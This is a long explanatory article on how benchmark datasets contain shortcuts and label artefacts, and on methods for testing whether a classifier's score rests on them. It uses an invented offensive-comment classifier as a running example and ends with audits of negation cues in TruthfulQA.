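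Annotators who only choose labels leave no writing style in the text, so the group's 500 comments are less exposed to this problem. But the annotators' judgments can still follow patterns. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) cites one study in which amateurs marked more text as hate speech than experts did, and another in which models' performance varied with the first language, age and education of the annotators who labelled their training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites research in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

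A random split puts the same annotators' judgments in the training and test sets, so a model can score higher by learning how strict those annotators are. Some researchers now hold out annotators as well as texts. *Beyond Demographics* (2025), which tests how well language models predict individuals' judgments, uses both kinds of split.

Sometimes the annotator is a language model. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found that classifiers trained on a language model's labels did badly on the same rare categories as that model. As the training data grew, their accuracy also levelled off earlier than that of classifiers trained on gold labels. If the language model had also labelled the test set, its weakness on rare categories would not have lowered the classifiers' scores.

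#### A model that passed the usual agreement of experts

In one medical example, a model matched one team's judgment. TUAB is a set of 2,993 EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) that specialists labelled normal or abnormal. Between 2017 and 2020, the best accuracy rose only from 85.4% to 89.8%. Some researchers suspected a ceiling near 90%, because specialists in ordinary practice agree with one another at about that rate.

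*Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (Zhu, Kandasamy and colleagues, 2024) then reached 99.0%. Many earlier systems had cut each recording into short windows and averaged the results, so a brief abnormality could disappear in the average. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a second model to combine the results. Their best system made two or three errors on the 276 test recordings, all among the same three. A specialist reviewed these three and found the evidence for one important sign of abnormality unclear in each.

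Their explanation is that a panel set TUAB's labels by consensus, and a model can learn to reproduce that panel's judgment even where other experts would disagree. The curators had also selected recordings for their relevance to the task, so the usual rate of expert agreement may not have applied to them. The result doesn't show how much each factor contributed. On a broader set of 26,504 recordings, with labels taken from clinicians' written reports, the same approach reached about 87%. This is near the top of the usual range of expert agreement, 82% to 88%, but as shown earlier, such a match does not establish a ceiling.

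### Where the items came from

In the broader EEG dataset, short recordings were more often abnormal, and the system padded them with zeros. Zhu and colleagues warn that a model could learn to treat the zeros as a sign of abnormality. This could not explain the 99%, because every TUAB recording was long enough to need no padding.

The source of a collection of comments affects which words and topics appear with which label, as with the football clubs in the running example. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes research from 2018 in which words for social groups became false signals of toxicity because abusive examples contained them too often. A model trained on such data may flag a harmless comment because it mentions one of the groups.

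Dialect has a similar effect. The same review cites a 2019 study of widely used hate-speech datasets, in which models were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. This pattern could come from how researchers collected the tweets or how annotators judged them, and a classifier's output alone does not show which.

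People may not be able to see the cue. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found that photographs of different subjects carry different traces of the camera and of later processing. For example, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. To test whether models use such traces, the researchers assigned one of 22 image-compression settings to each category in ImageNet and varied the share of training images that followed this rule.

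When the link between compression setting and category was strong, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same rule as the training set. The shortcut would therefore have looked like progress on a test set collected the same way as the training data.

### Wrong labels that larger models match

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten popular datasets (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). A program flagged items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the recorded label, and five online workers judged each flagged item that was checked. About half the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. Of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, 2,916 had wrong labels, and for 1,428 of these most workers chose the label the program suggested.

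Northcutt and colleagues then ranked 34 existing models on these correctable images alone. NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the original, wrong labels but 29th against the corrected ones. The much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The models had not trained on these images, so the large ones could not have memorised the wrong labels and must have been better at predicting them. The same trend appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10.

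Rankings on the full ImageNet set were largely unchanged after correction, because the correctable images made up only 2.9% of the data. If that share had been about 9%, ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. Labels for offensiveness could easily contain that many systematic errors, but getting people to agree on the corrections would be much harder.

The choice of images probably exaggerates the reversal. ResNet-50's predictions helped select the suspicious labels and supplied the alternatives that workers confirmed, so it and similar models had an advantage on the corrected labels. ResNet-50 rose to second place. Northcutt and colleagues do not establish the cause of the reversal. The larger models may have learned errors from the training labels, or developers may have tuned them on data with the same errors.

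### Why training favours simple, predictive features

Training reduces a model's errors on the recorded labels, whether the model learns the target concept or an artefact. What it learns depends partly on how often a feature matches the label and how easily a network can extract that feature. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) calls these properties predictivity and availability. Once a network has removed most of its error by using an easy feature, training does little to push it towards a harder one.

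In 2020, Shah and colleagues showed networks a handwritten digit beside a photograph of a car or a truck. Either image alone was enough to identify the category, but the networks used only the digit. Replacing the photograph did not change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports networks that do use the photograph.

A model can rely on an easily learned feature even when another feature predicts the labels better. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that networks classified textures from a few coarse components of the image, although the fine detail was more predictive. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a mathematical account, mainly for simple networks, in which networks learn shortcut features faster and these features still have more influence on the output after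 training.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain the preference as a trade-off between the complexity of a rule and its errors. They treat training as a search for the rule with the lowest total cost:

total cost = L + N × D

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and N is the number of training examples. D is the average number of extra bits needed to record each label because the rule predicts it less well than the best possible rule would. With invented costs for the running example, the totals are:

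| Rule | L | D | Total for 500 comments | Total for 10,000 | Total for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swear words only | 100 | 0.5 | 350 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Target concept | 700 | 0.1 | 750 | 1,700 | 10,700 |
| Target concept and annotators' habits | 4,700 | 0 | 4,700 | 4,700 | 4,700 |

The swear-word rule best balances simplicity and fit up to 1,500 comments. The concept does so from there to 40,000, and beyond that the annotators' more complicated habits are worth learning too. More data can therefore lead a model to drop one kind of shortcut and later learn another.

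Marty and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. In one set-up, the digit's colour was a simpler but less reliable clue than its shape. In another, watermarks predicted the label well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape in the first set-up and from shape to watermarks in the second. The dataset sizes at which they switched correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. However, the switches were more gradual than the theory implies, and real comments contain many overlapping clues that are harder to separate.

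Extra data does not always lead a network to learn the more complex feature. Paren trained small networks on artificial puzzles in which the label depends on whether a hidden subset of bits contains an odd number of ones. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, handled noisy features better than a simpler type did, but they learned complicated features poorly even with a lot of data. With the amount of training fixed, adding new examples could even lower their final accuracy. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the simpler networks and used different training settings, so the type of network may not fully explain the difference.

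Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data makes complex concepts easier to learn, which should help large language models, but these models still rely on simple cues. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) compared the accuracy of models that process images and text when the right answer was longer than the alternatives and when it was shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 12.5 points more accurate when the right answer was longer. For the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the difference was 43.2 points.

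A model may also rely on a cue more than its human labellers did. *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers* (Gao, Gales and Knill, 2026) examines two systems that mark language learners' spoken English, one from the audio and one from a transcript. Learners could exploit certain features to raise their marks without improving their English, and both systems' marks correlated more strongly with those features than the human reference marks did.

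## How can one test whether a score rests on shortcuts?

Suppose two classifiers both score 82% on the 500 comments. One of them, the concept classifier, judges whether a comment is offensive, though imperfectly. The other, the swear-word classifier, answers "offensive" whenever a comment contains a swear word and "not offensive" otherwise. Several tests might tell them apart, and most of these can also mislead. To see what each would show, let the swear words fall like this:

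| Votes for "offensive" | With a swear word | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| 2 of 3 | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| 1 of 3 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 0 of 3 | 15 | 260 | 275 |

The swear-word classifier is right on 60 + 40 + 50 + 260 = 410 comments. Suppose the concept classifier is also right on 410 (320 of the 350 unanimous comments and 90 of the 150 split ones), and that its errors are unrelated to swearing.

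### Baselines that ought to fail

The easiest test to run is a partial-input baseline, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*. Researchers choose a part of the input that should not be enough to find the label, then train a new model from scratch and test it using only that part of each item. If the model does clearly better than always guessing the most common label, some of the benchmark can be solved in an unintended way.

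A comment has no obvious half to remove, but the research group could train a model on the forum's name or the comment's length alone. It could also train a model too simple for the task, such as one that only counts words, on the whole comment. In *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) tested simple classifiers on 19 benchmarks, including tests of moral judgment, metaphor and legal reasoning, using counts of words and word pairs or measures of readability. The classifiers predicted the labels well above chance on several benchmarks. Language models did not do noticeably better on those benchmarks than on the others, so the labels were not predictable simply because the tasks were easy.

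In the running example, a word-list baseline scores 82%, against 70% for always answering "not offensive", so swear words predict the labels. But the baseline's score is a fact about the dataset, and would be the same whichever of the two classifiers the group was assessing.

To connect the baseline to a particular model, researchers often follow Gururangan and colleagues in comparing the model's accuracy on the items the baseline gets right and the items the baseline gets wrong. The swear-word classifier scores 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. The concept classifier scores about 85% and 70%. It makes no use of swear words, but it has a 14-point gap because 60 of the 90 comments the baseline gets wrong are split, and every model does worse on split comments. Among unanimous comments alone, the concept classifier scores 91% in both groups. The comparison is therefore much more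 informative when researchers make it among comments with the same level of agreement.

Pacchiardi and colleagues compared language models in this way but did not hold agreement constant. Models often did better on the items that word counts had solved than on the rest. However, some models showed almost no gap on benchmarks with highly predictable labels, and others showed a large gap where word counts predicted little. The researchers describe their evidence as inconclusive.

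A capable model can also succeed on partial input by reasoning well. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options from three multiple-choice benchmarks without the questions. All of the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on school science. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on shallow cues, for example choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or tried to work out the missing question. On the science items, the question they inferred matched the real one 83% of the time when their answer was right and 9% when it was wrong. The models may have seen some of the questions in training, and written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, although this reasoning passed three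 standard checks.

*BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, reports that models are much more accurate on items they can answer without the question, but slightly less accurate on the narrower set of items the toolkit flags as containing shortcuts than on other items.

#### When the baseline fails

A dataset may contain artefacts even if the baseline does no better than chance. Feng and colleagues showed this by altering the sentence pairs in SNLI. In one version, they added a code word to each sentence of a pair, chosen so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A model that saw both sentences could score 100% without understanding either, but a model that saw only one would gain nothing from its code word. In a more extreme version, they kept only the code words, and a model that saw one of the two could do no better than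 chance.

They then looked for a natural case in the original SNLI, where BERT scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with only the second. When they added only the last noun of the first sentence, the score rose to 74.6%, so BERT could now solve 15% of the items that had seemed to need the full input. For example, having seen only the word "camera" from the first sentence, it correctly judged that "The young boy is crying" contradicted that sentence. In the training captions, children near cameras tend to be smiling.

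Comments could contain a hidden cue in the same way. Suppose swearing correlated with offence on football forums and with friendliness on gaming forums. A baseline given only the swear words might fail, and so might one given only the forum's name, but a model given both would have a strong shortcut.

### Training on the test set

A baseline trained on the training set can find only the regularities that the training and test sets share. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* that designers also search the test set for regularities before they release it. Their benchmarks contain questions about images or videos. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a language model on four of them without the images or videos, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this for each part, so that every question is scored with a model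 that did not train on it. They then subtract the score the model had before this training, because what it already knew is not a regularity of the test set.

| Benchmark | Score before training | Score after training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

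VSI-Bench and CV-Bench, which have the largest gains, use questions built from templates. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer 2. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books were the closer object in 60 of 64 cases.

An ordinary test without images would have missed some of these shortcuts. Before training on the test set, the model scored about as low on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) as on MMStar, whose makers had selected questions that need the image. Training then added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar. On MMMU, by contrast, GPT-4o, a much stronger model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, but training on the test set added nothing. GPT-4o probably relied on general knowledge.

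Models can learn such regularities without seeing the test set. When Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Nearly all of the gain could therefore have come from the text.

A small gain does not show that a benchmark is free of shortcuts, since a stronger model might find more and no text-only model can find artefacts in the pictures. The gains also vary between runs, from about 13 to 18 points on CV-Bench. Questions about the same scene can end up in different parts of the data, which inflates the result, although keeping them together lowered the VSI-Bench gain only to 17.0.

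The research group could train a model on 400 of its test comments and score it on the other 100, repeating this five times with a different 100 each time and keeping comments from the same thread on the same side of the split. It would have to restrict the model to features such as swear words, length and forum name. A model with the full text would also learn to recognise offence, so its gain would not show whether it had learned that or the shortcuts.

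### New annotators, new sources and new items

Unlike baselines, which describe the data, collecting new data tests the classifier directly. The meaning of a drop in score depends on what has changed. If new people label the same 500 comments and the score falls, the classifier was partly predicting judgments particular to the original annotators. If the group collects new comments from the same forums under the same instructions, a fall suggests that developers had fitted their models to the old test set or that its answers had leaked. Neither test would reveal the swear-word classifier's shortcut, because swear words would predict the new labels about as well as the old ones.

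Testing on comments from a different source might show whether a score rests on a shortcut. Suppose that 500 comments from a forum for gaming friends again include 150 offensive ones, but 200 comments contain swear words and only 80 of those are offensive. The swear-word classifier is right on the 80 offensive comments with swear words and the 230 inoffensive comments without them, which is 310 comments, or 62%. The concept classifier should stay near 82% if the new comments are no harder to judge.

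The new comments may well be harder. If the share of split comments doubled from 30% to 60%, the concept classifier's score would fall from 82% to about 73% with no shortcut involved. Choosing new comments that match the old ones in how far annotators agree controls for this less well than it seems to, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found for ImageNet in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*.

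One group of researchers built a second ImageNet test set from new photographs. They chose photographs whose labels annotators had accepted about as often as those in the old set, but models still scored 11.7 points lower on the new set. Engstrom and colleagues later showed every new photograph and a sample of the old ones to 40 annotators each. These annotators accepted 85.2% of the labels on the old photographs and 80.7% on the new, whereas in the original measurements the rate had been slightly higher for the new set. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that 3.6 of the 11.7 points remained unexplained, give or take 1.5.

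The error came from matching on a small number of votes. The new photographs came from a pool with more doubtful images, so a high acceptance rate was more often due to luck. The same would happen with comments. Suppose every comment is either clear, with 95% of people on one side, or contested, with 70% on one side. Suppose also that contested comments make up 20% of the old source and 60% of the new one. If the group keeps only comments on which three annotators were unanimous, about 10% of the old ones will still be contested, compared with 39% of the new ones. Collecting fresh votes on both sets after the matching would reveal the difference.

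To check whether their method of making new items also makes them harder, researchers can apply it to benchmarks where they expect no drop in score. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn mathematics problems into short programs that produce new versions and compute the answers. Sixteen models averaged 84.5% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a US school competition, but 70.3% on the new versions, and every model's score fell. The drop was half as large on the 2025 AIME problems, which had circulated for less time. The same method left the average almost unchanged on GSM8K, which is well known but easy, and on Beyond-AIME, which is hard but less well known. Familiarity with the original problems explains this pattern better than added difficulty does.

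No program can compute whether a comment is offensive, so the group would need annotators to label each new comment. It could still apply the same logic by including a control classifier that cannot use the suspected shortcut, such as one whose input has every swear word replaced by a blank. If that classifier's score falls as far as the others, the new comments are probably harder. Geva and colleagues' control for unseen annotators, which moved a few of those annotators' examples into the training set, serves the same purpose.

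### Edited items

An edit can change one thing about an item at a time, whereas new sources differ from old ones in many ways at once. For a contrast set, experts make small changes to a test item that usually change its correct label, then check whether the model's answer changes too. For counterfactual rewrites, people receive an item and a different label, and revise the text just enough to fit the new label. Researchers can also write items from scratch so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer.

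The best-known example of the third approach is HANS, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2019. In MNLI, which covers more genres than SNLI, a second sentence that shares many words with the first often follows from it. HANS contains pairs that share almost all their words, but in half of them the second sentence does not follow. For instance, "The judge was helped by the lawyer" does not imply "The judge helped the lawyer". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that BERT models trained on MNLI score around 84% on MNLI but only about 52% on HANS, where guessing scores 50%. RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive early training, scored 74.5% on HANS after the same MNLI training, so the artefact in the data did not affect both models equally.

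Failure on such items shows that a model's rule doesn't work for them, but the cause may be something other than the suspected shortcut, such as unfamiliar grammar. Success is convincing only if the items include both harmless texts that the shortcut would label offensive and offensive texts that it would miss. A classifier that rarely answers "offensive" would do very well on friendly banter with swear words, so the test set also needs polite insults without swear words.

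Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model relies on a known artefact by editing its inputs. A RoBERTa model given only the second sentence of each SNLI pair scored 70%, while one given both sentences scored 91%. They took pairs that either the one-sentence model or a simple word-count model had labelled correctly, and rewrote only the first sentence so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the second sentence says that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, and the edit changes the setting in the first sentence from a green field to the Sahara. They made 300 such items from SNLI and 300 from a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a conclusion.

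A model that ignored the first sentence would keep giving the old answer. The full RoBERTa model gave the new answer on 75% to 90% of items for most kinds of edit. The exception was SNLI pairs that changed from "neutral" to "entailment", where it gave the new answer on only 42%. A word-count model scored 16% on the SNLI items and 24% on the others, so the edits had not introduced an easy new cue. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a successful baseline is only a warning that models might be ignoring the rest of the input. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated the test on more tasks and datasets and found that some models do rely on partial input, depending on the task and the data.

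#### Edits to contested items

In Srikanth and Rudinger's study, one person edited each item and another labelled the edited version without knowing the intended answer. The two agreed with kappas of 0.78 and 0.76. Judging offensiveness takes more than one person, because an edit can change how many people object without changing the majority view. For example, perhaps 80% of people would call "You're a bloody idiot" offensive, and 65% would say the same of "You're an idiot".

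The group should therefore have several people judge each version, and compare the change in the classifier's probability of "offensive" with the change in the share of annotators who choose that label. In this example, a 15-point drop in the classifier's probability would match the change among annotators. The swear-word classifier's probability would drop from 100% to 0%.

With three annotators per version, the measured change for this one comment would have a standard error of about 36 points. Averaging the change over 100 such pairs would reduce the error to 3.6 points, small enough to reveal a heavy reliance on swear words. The two versions should go to different annotators, since someone who sees both may judge the edit instead of the comment.

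### Scoring by agreement and on corrected labels

The group can use its existing votes to score unanimous and split comments separately. Errors on unanimous comments are more likely to be the classifier's own, but the comparison doesn't reveal the shortcut in the example, where both classifiers score 91% on unanimous comments and 60% on split ones. The swear-word cue works best where annotators agree, because swear words occur in 80% of the comments that all three annotators called offensive and in 5% of those that none did.

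The useful comments are the 30 unanimous ones for which swearing is a misleading cue: 15 offensive comments without a swear word and 15 harmless comments with one. The concept classifier gets about 27 of them right and the swear-word classifier gets none. That difference is obvious even in 30 comments, but partial reliance on swear words would be much harder to detect, because a score of 91% on 30 comments has a standard error of five percentage points.

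Correcting labels helps if the annotators took the same shortcut as the classifier. Suppose a more careful panel decides that 20 comments with the gold label "offensive" are really friendly banter. The swear-word classifier now gets all 20 wrong and falls to 78%. The concept classifier gains wherever it had already answered "not offensive". The panel should not use the predictions of a model under test to choose which labels to review, because this would give that model an advantage, as in the ImageNet corrections by Northcutt and colleagues. If the labels are contested, the new panel may also simply hold different views from the first annotators. Unless its members can give a reason that those annotators would accept, the "correction" replaces one group's judgment with another's.

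### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also use attribution methods, which score each word or pixel by its influence on the answer, to try to see what a model uses. If the scores for many harmless comments concentrate on swear words, researchers have reason to suspect a shortcut. But when a swear word is itself the insult, it might score highly whether or not the classifier relies on a shortcut. Different attribution methods can also disagree, and plausible scores may still misrepresent what the model does.

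Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested how closely plausible attribution maps correspond to good behaviour. They pasted pictures of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut that matched the type of clothing in up to 95% of the training images. The shortcut was a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background, or a tint over the whole picture. They used explanation-guided training, which rewards a network for agreeing with human judgments about which parts of an image matter. Two of the methods penalised the network when its attributions fell outside the clothing. Another added training images with everything except the clothing masked out.

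The methods that acted on attributions increased the share falling on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they improved accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average when the shortcut no longer predicted the label. Training on masked images improved accuracy by up to 4.8 points and made the network rely more on the clothing, although its attributions improved less. It worked best against the square and the stronger background cues, and less well against the tint, which also covers the clothing. The images were artificial, but the results show that training can make a network's attributions look better while changing its decisions very little.

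#### Probes and what a model uses

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a model's internal activity. If a probe can tell from that activity whether a comment contains a swear word, the information is present. That does not show that the model uses it. Imagine a model that reduces each comment to two numbers, the count of swear words (s) and the strength of any personal attack (a), and then calculates:

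score for "offensive" = 0 × s + 1 × a

A probe would recover the number of swear words perfectly even though changing that number would never change the classifier's answer. Real models carry forward a lot of information from their input, and a good concept classifier probably has to recognise swear words to understand sentences that contain them. The probe would therefore succeed both on a classifier that relies on swear words for its answer and on one that doesn't.

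To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's answer changes. They can do this inside the model, but it is hard to remove one piece of information without damaging others. Ravuru and Srivastava erased the internal directions linked to eight kinds of sentiment word from a BERT model that classified film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 72%. Yet when they rewrote reviews to remove such words while keeping the opinion, the model's probabilities moved by less than one percentage point on average. The erasure had probably damaged the model's general sense of whether a review was favourable.

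#### Finding cues automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava's main method, UNMASK, tests whether a classifier relies on shortcuts by changing the text. A language model reads examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns and writes a short program to detect each one. UNMASK keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in another. A language model then rewrites texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and a different language model checks that the label still applies. If the classifier's probability for the label the pattern predicted falls reliably, the classifier depended on what the rewrite removed.

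On MNLI, this procedure selected ten patterns, including shared words and negation. BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. The tenth pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had the strongest statistical link to its label, but the test found no reliable effect on either model. That may be because only 27 usable pairs were available, so the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

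The method also produced ten patterns for CivilComments, a large set of online comments labelled toxic or not. Removing mentions of religious, ethnic or other social groups lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 to 52 points. Removing derogatory terms such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect, about 66 points. Each figure is an upper limit for its pattern, since a rewrite usually removed several patterns at once. The figures also rest on the assumption that the rewritten comments were as toxic as the originals. One reviewer checked 50 of them and thought 49 had kept their label, but a comment can keep its label and still become much milder.

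### The two classifiers compared

For the invented classifiers, the tests would give roughly these results:

| Test | Concept classifier | Swear-word classifier | What would stay ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-list baseline | Baseline scores 82% | Baseline scores 82% | Every result, since the classifier plays no part |
| Comments the baseline gets right, then wrong | 85%, 70% | 100%, 0% | A moderate gap, unless agreement is held equal |
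| Unanimous, then split comments | 91%, 60% | 91%, 60% | Every result, unless the cue is separated out |
| Fresh comments from the same forums | About 82% | About 82% | A steady score |
| Comments from the gaming forum | About 82% | 62% | A drop, if the new comments are more contested |
| Clear-cut comments edited against the cue | About 91% | 0% | A middling score, if the edits read unnaturally |
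| 20 banter comments relabelled | Depends on its answers to them | 78% | Any change, if the new panel has different views |
| Probe for swear words | Succeeds | Succeeds | Success |
| Swear words removed from insults | Probability changes about as much as the annotators' share | "Offensive" becomes "not offensive" | A large change, if nobody rejudged the edited comments |

Real classifiers will usually fall between these two, and the tests may give conflicting results. If a classifier does badly on the gaming forum but well on edited comments, it may be using a different cue, such as the names of football clubs, or the forum may be harder to judge. If it does well on the gaming forum but badly on edited comments, the edits may be clumsy, or swear words may predict offence on both forums. A classifier that passes all the tests for swearing could still depend on a cue that nobody has thought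 to test.

The most informative approach here combines two tests, one on clear-cut comments edited in both directions and rejudged by several people, and the other on data from a new source where the cue works differently. Both tests can separate the classifiers by a wide margin, and misleading results usually have different causes in each.

### When is a swear word part of the concept?

Swear words are evidence of offensiveness, although these tests treat them as a distraction from it. In the example, 100 of the 140 comments with a swear word have the gold label "offensive", so a classifier given only the presence of a swear word should put the probability of that label at 71%. The swear-word classifier is flawed because it receives the whole comment but doesn't use the rest of it. It gives the same answer whether the word is aimed at a person or at a broken printer.

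Ravuru and Srivastava's results show how difficult it is to distinguish shortcuts from legitimate evidence. Their method proposed words such as "terrible" as possible shortcuts in film reviews, where such words ordinarily express the opinion that the label records. BERT's answers hardly changed when a rewrite expressed the same opinion differently, as expected of a model that had learned the concept. Derogatory terms are less certain, because calling someone an idiot is arguably what makes a comment toxic. A drop of 66 points after the word is removed could therefore reflect a shortcut or a reasonable response to a milder comment.

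Asking people to judge the text with and without the word helps to show whether the classifier is relying on a shortcut. If removing the word lowers the share of annotators who object by 15 points and the classifier's probability by 60 points, the classifier gives the word too much weight. If both fall by 60 points, the word is part of the concept as those annotators apply it. They might still be reacting to the word out of haste, and researchers could test that by asking some of them to judge more slowly and give reasons.

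An average can also hide two different concepts. Suppose a quarter of people object to any comment with a certain swear word, and the word makes no difference to anyone else. Adding it to a harmless comment would raise the share who object by 25 percentage points. A classifier that raised its probability by the same amount would describe the population correctly, although no individual judges that way. Sandri and colleagues found such differences among the annotators of offensive tweets.

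Whether the swear-word classifier relies on a shortcut may depend on what the benchmark is for. A website for children might ban all swearing, friendly or not. If the group's instructions defined "offensive" by that rule, the classifier would be applying that definition exactly, and its 18% error would come from annotators who had not followed them.

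## What have audits found in benchmarks of truth, deception and other contested judgments?

In a well-known truthfulness benchmark, the word "no" is a cue much like swear words in the running example. It appears far more often in right answers than in wrong ones, partly for good reason, and a program with no knowledge of the subject can use it to score higher. Researchers have found similar cues in benchmarks for detecting made-up answers, fake news, lies and depression.

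### TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions meant to catch language models repeating popular misconceptions. Models at first answered in their own words, and the best was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. A multiple-choice version gave one true answer and four or five false ones.

Many of the false options were paraphrases of one another. If two options say in different words that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, neither can be the only right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, credit Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja with showing that picking the odd one out often finds the right answer on this version. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that even a small classifier using such tricks came close to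 the best published scores without access to the questions.

TruthfulQA's makers responded in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA* (2025) with a version that has one true and one false answer per question. They also argued that models had gained little from the old flaw. If the extra options had given useful hints, capable models should have scored higher with them, but nearly all models scored higher on the new version. This is weak evidence, because guessing is easier with two options. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses the rest at random scores 80% with two options and 68% with five. Even if it could always rule out two of the five, it would score only 73%.

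The new version of TruthfulQA also contains cues to the right answer. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. Where a benchmark had no training set, they trained the model on half of the test items and scored it on the other half. The model scored 83% on the new TruthfulQA, where guessing gives 50%.

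Some of that 83% may reflect knowledge, because a model can reject "You grow watermelons in your stomach" without seeing the question. To rule out knowledge, Namjoo and colleagues used a classifier that saw only six features of each answer: the number of negation words, whether it opens with one, the amount of hedging, the number of words, their length and how often they repeat. They fitted a logistic regression to the 1,580 answers in the 790 available pairs, always testing it on pairs left out of training.

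The classifier labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly. Its AUC was 0.715, where guessing scores 0.5. Most of its advantage over guessing came from negation. About 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. "No" occurs in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, accuracy fell to 58.2% and AUC to 0.592.

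#### Is negation a shortcut here?

Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often the natural way to correct a misconception. If someone asks what happens when you crack your knuckles too much, "nothing in particular" may be right. Rewriting every true answer in TruthfulQA without a negation would make the benchmark less like real conversation. But a model that denies every claim would also do well, so TruthfulQA alone can't show whether a model denies false claims in particular or claims in general.

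To separate truth from style, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answer has the negations, hedges and extra length, and the true answer is short and plain. They made another 131 pairs on ordinary factual questions, with no instructions to favour or avoid these features. A second language model and then the researchers checked the answers. The researchers trained nine classifiers on TruthfulQA, each using the internal representations of a different language model.

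On the ordinary pairs, the nine classifiers scored between 53% and 68%. On the reversed pairs they scored between 27% and 63%, with five below 50%. A classifier that had merely failed to learn about truth would score around 50%, so the lowest scores suggest that those classifiers had learned to treat negation as a sign of truth. The six-feature classifier got every reversed pair wrong but still scored 59.5% on the ordinary pairs, so its features may be weakly related to truth even outside TruthfulQA.

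Some of the reversed pairs read oddly, though. One false answer is "Nobody towered over Napoleon more than his own guards". An automatic check also flagged 40 of the pairs because the rewriting might have changed the claim. The odd wording could have confused the classifiers, apart from any effect of the reversal.

These classifiers also learned from TruthfulQA itself which cues mark true answers, whereas chatbots are normally tested without such training and may ignore the cues. On a trimmed version of TruthfulQA that nearly balances the six features, 14 open models ranked much as they had on the full set, with a correlation of 0.92. This suggests that differences in how much models exploit these features don't explain most of the ranking. The 14 models were fairly small, and some were several years old.

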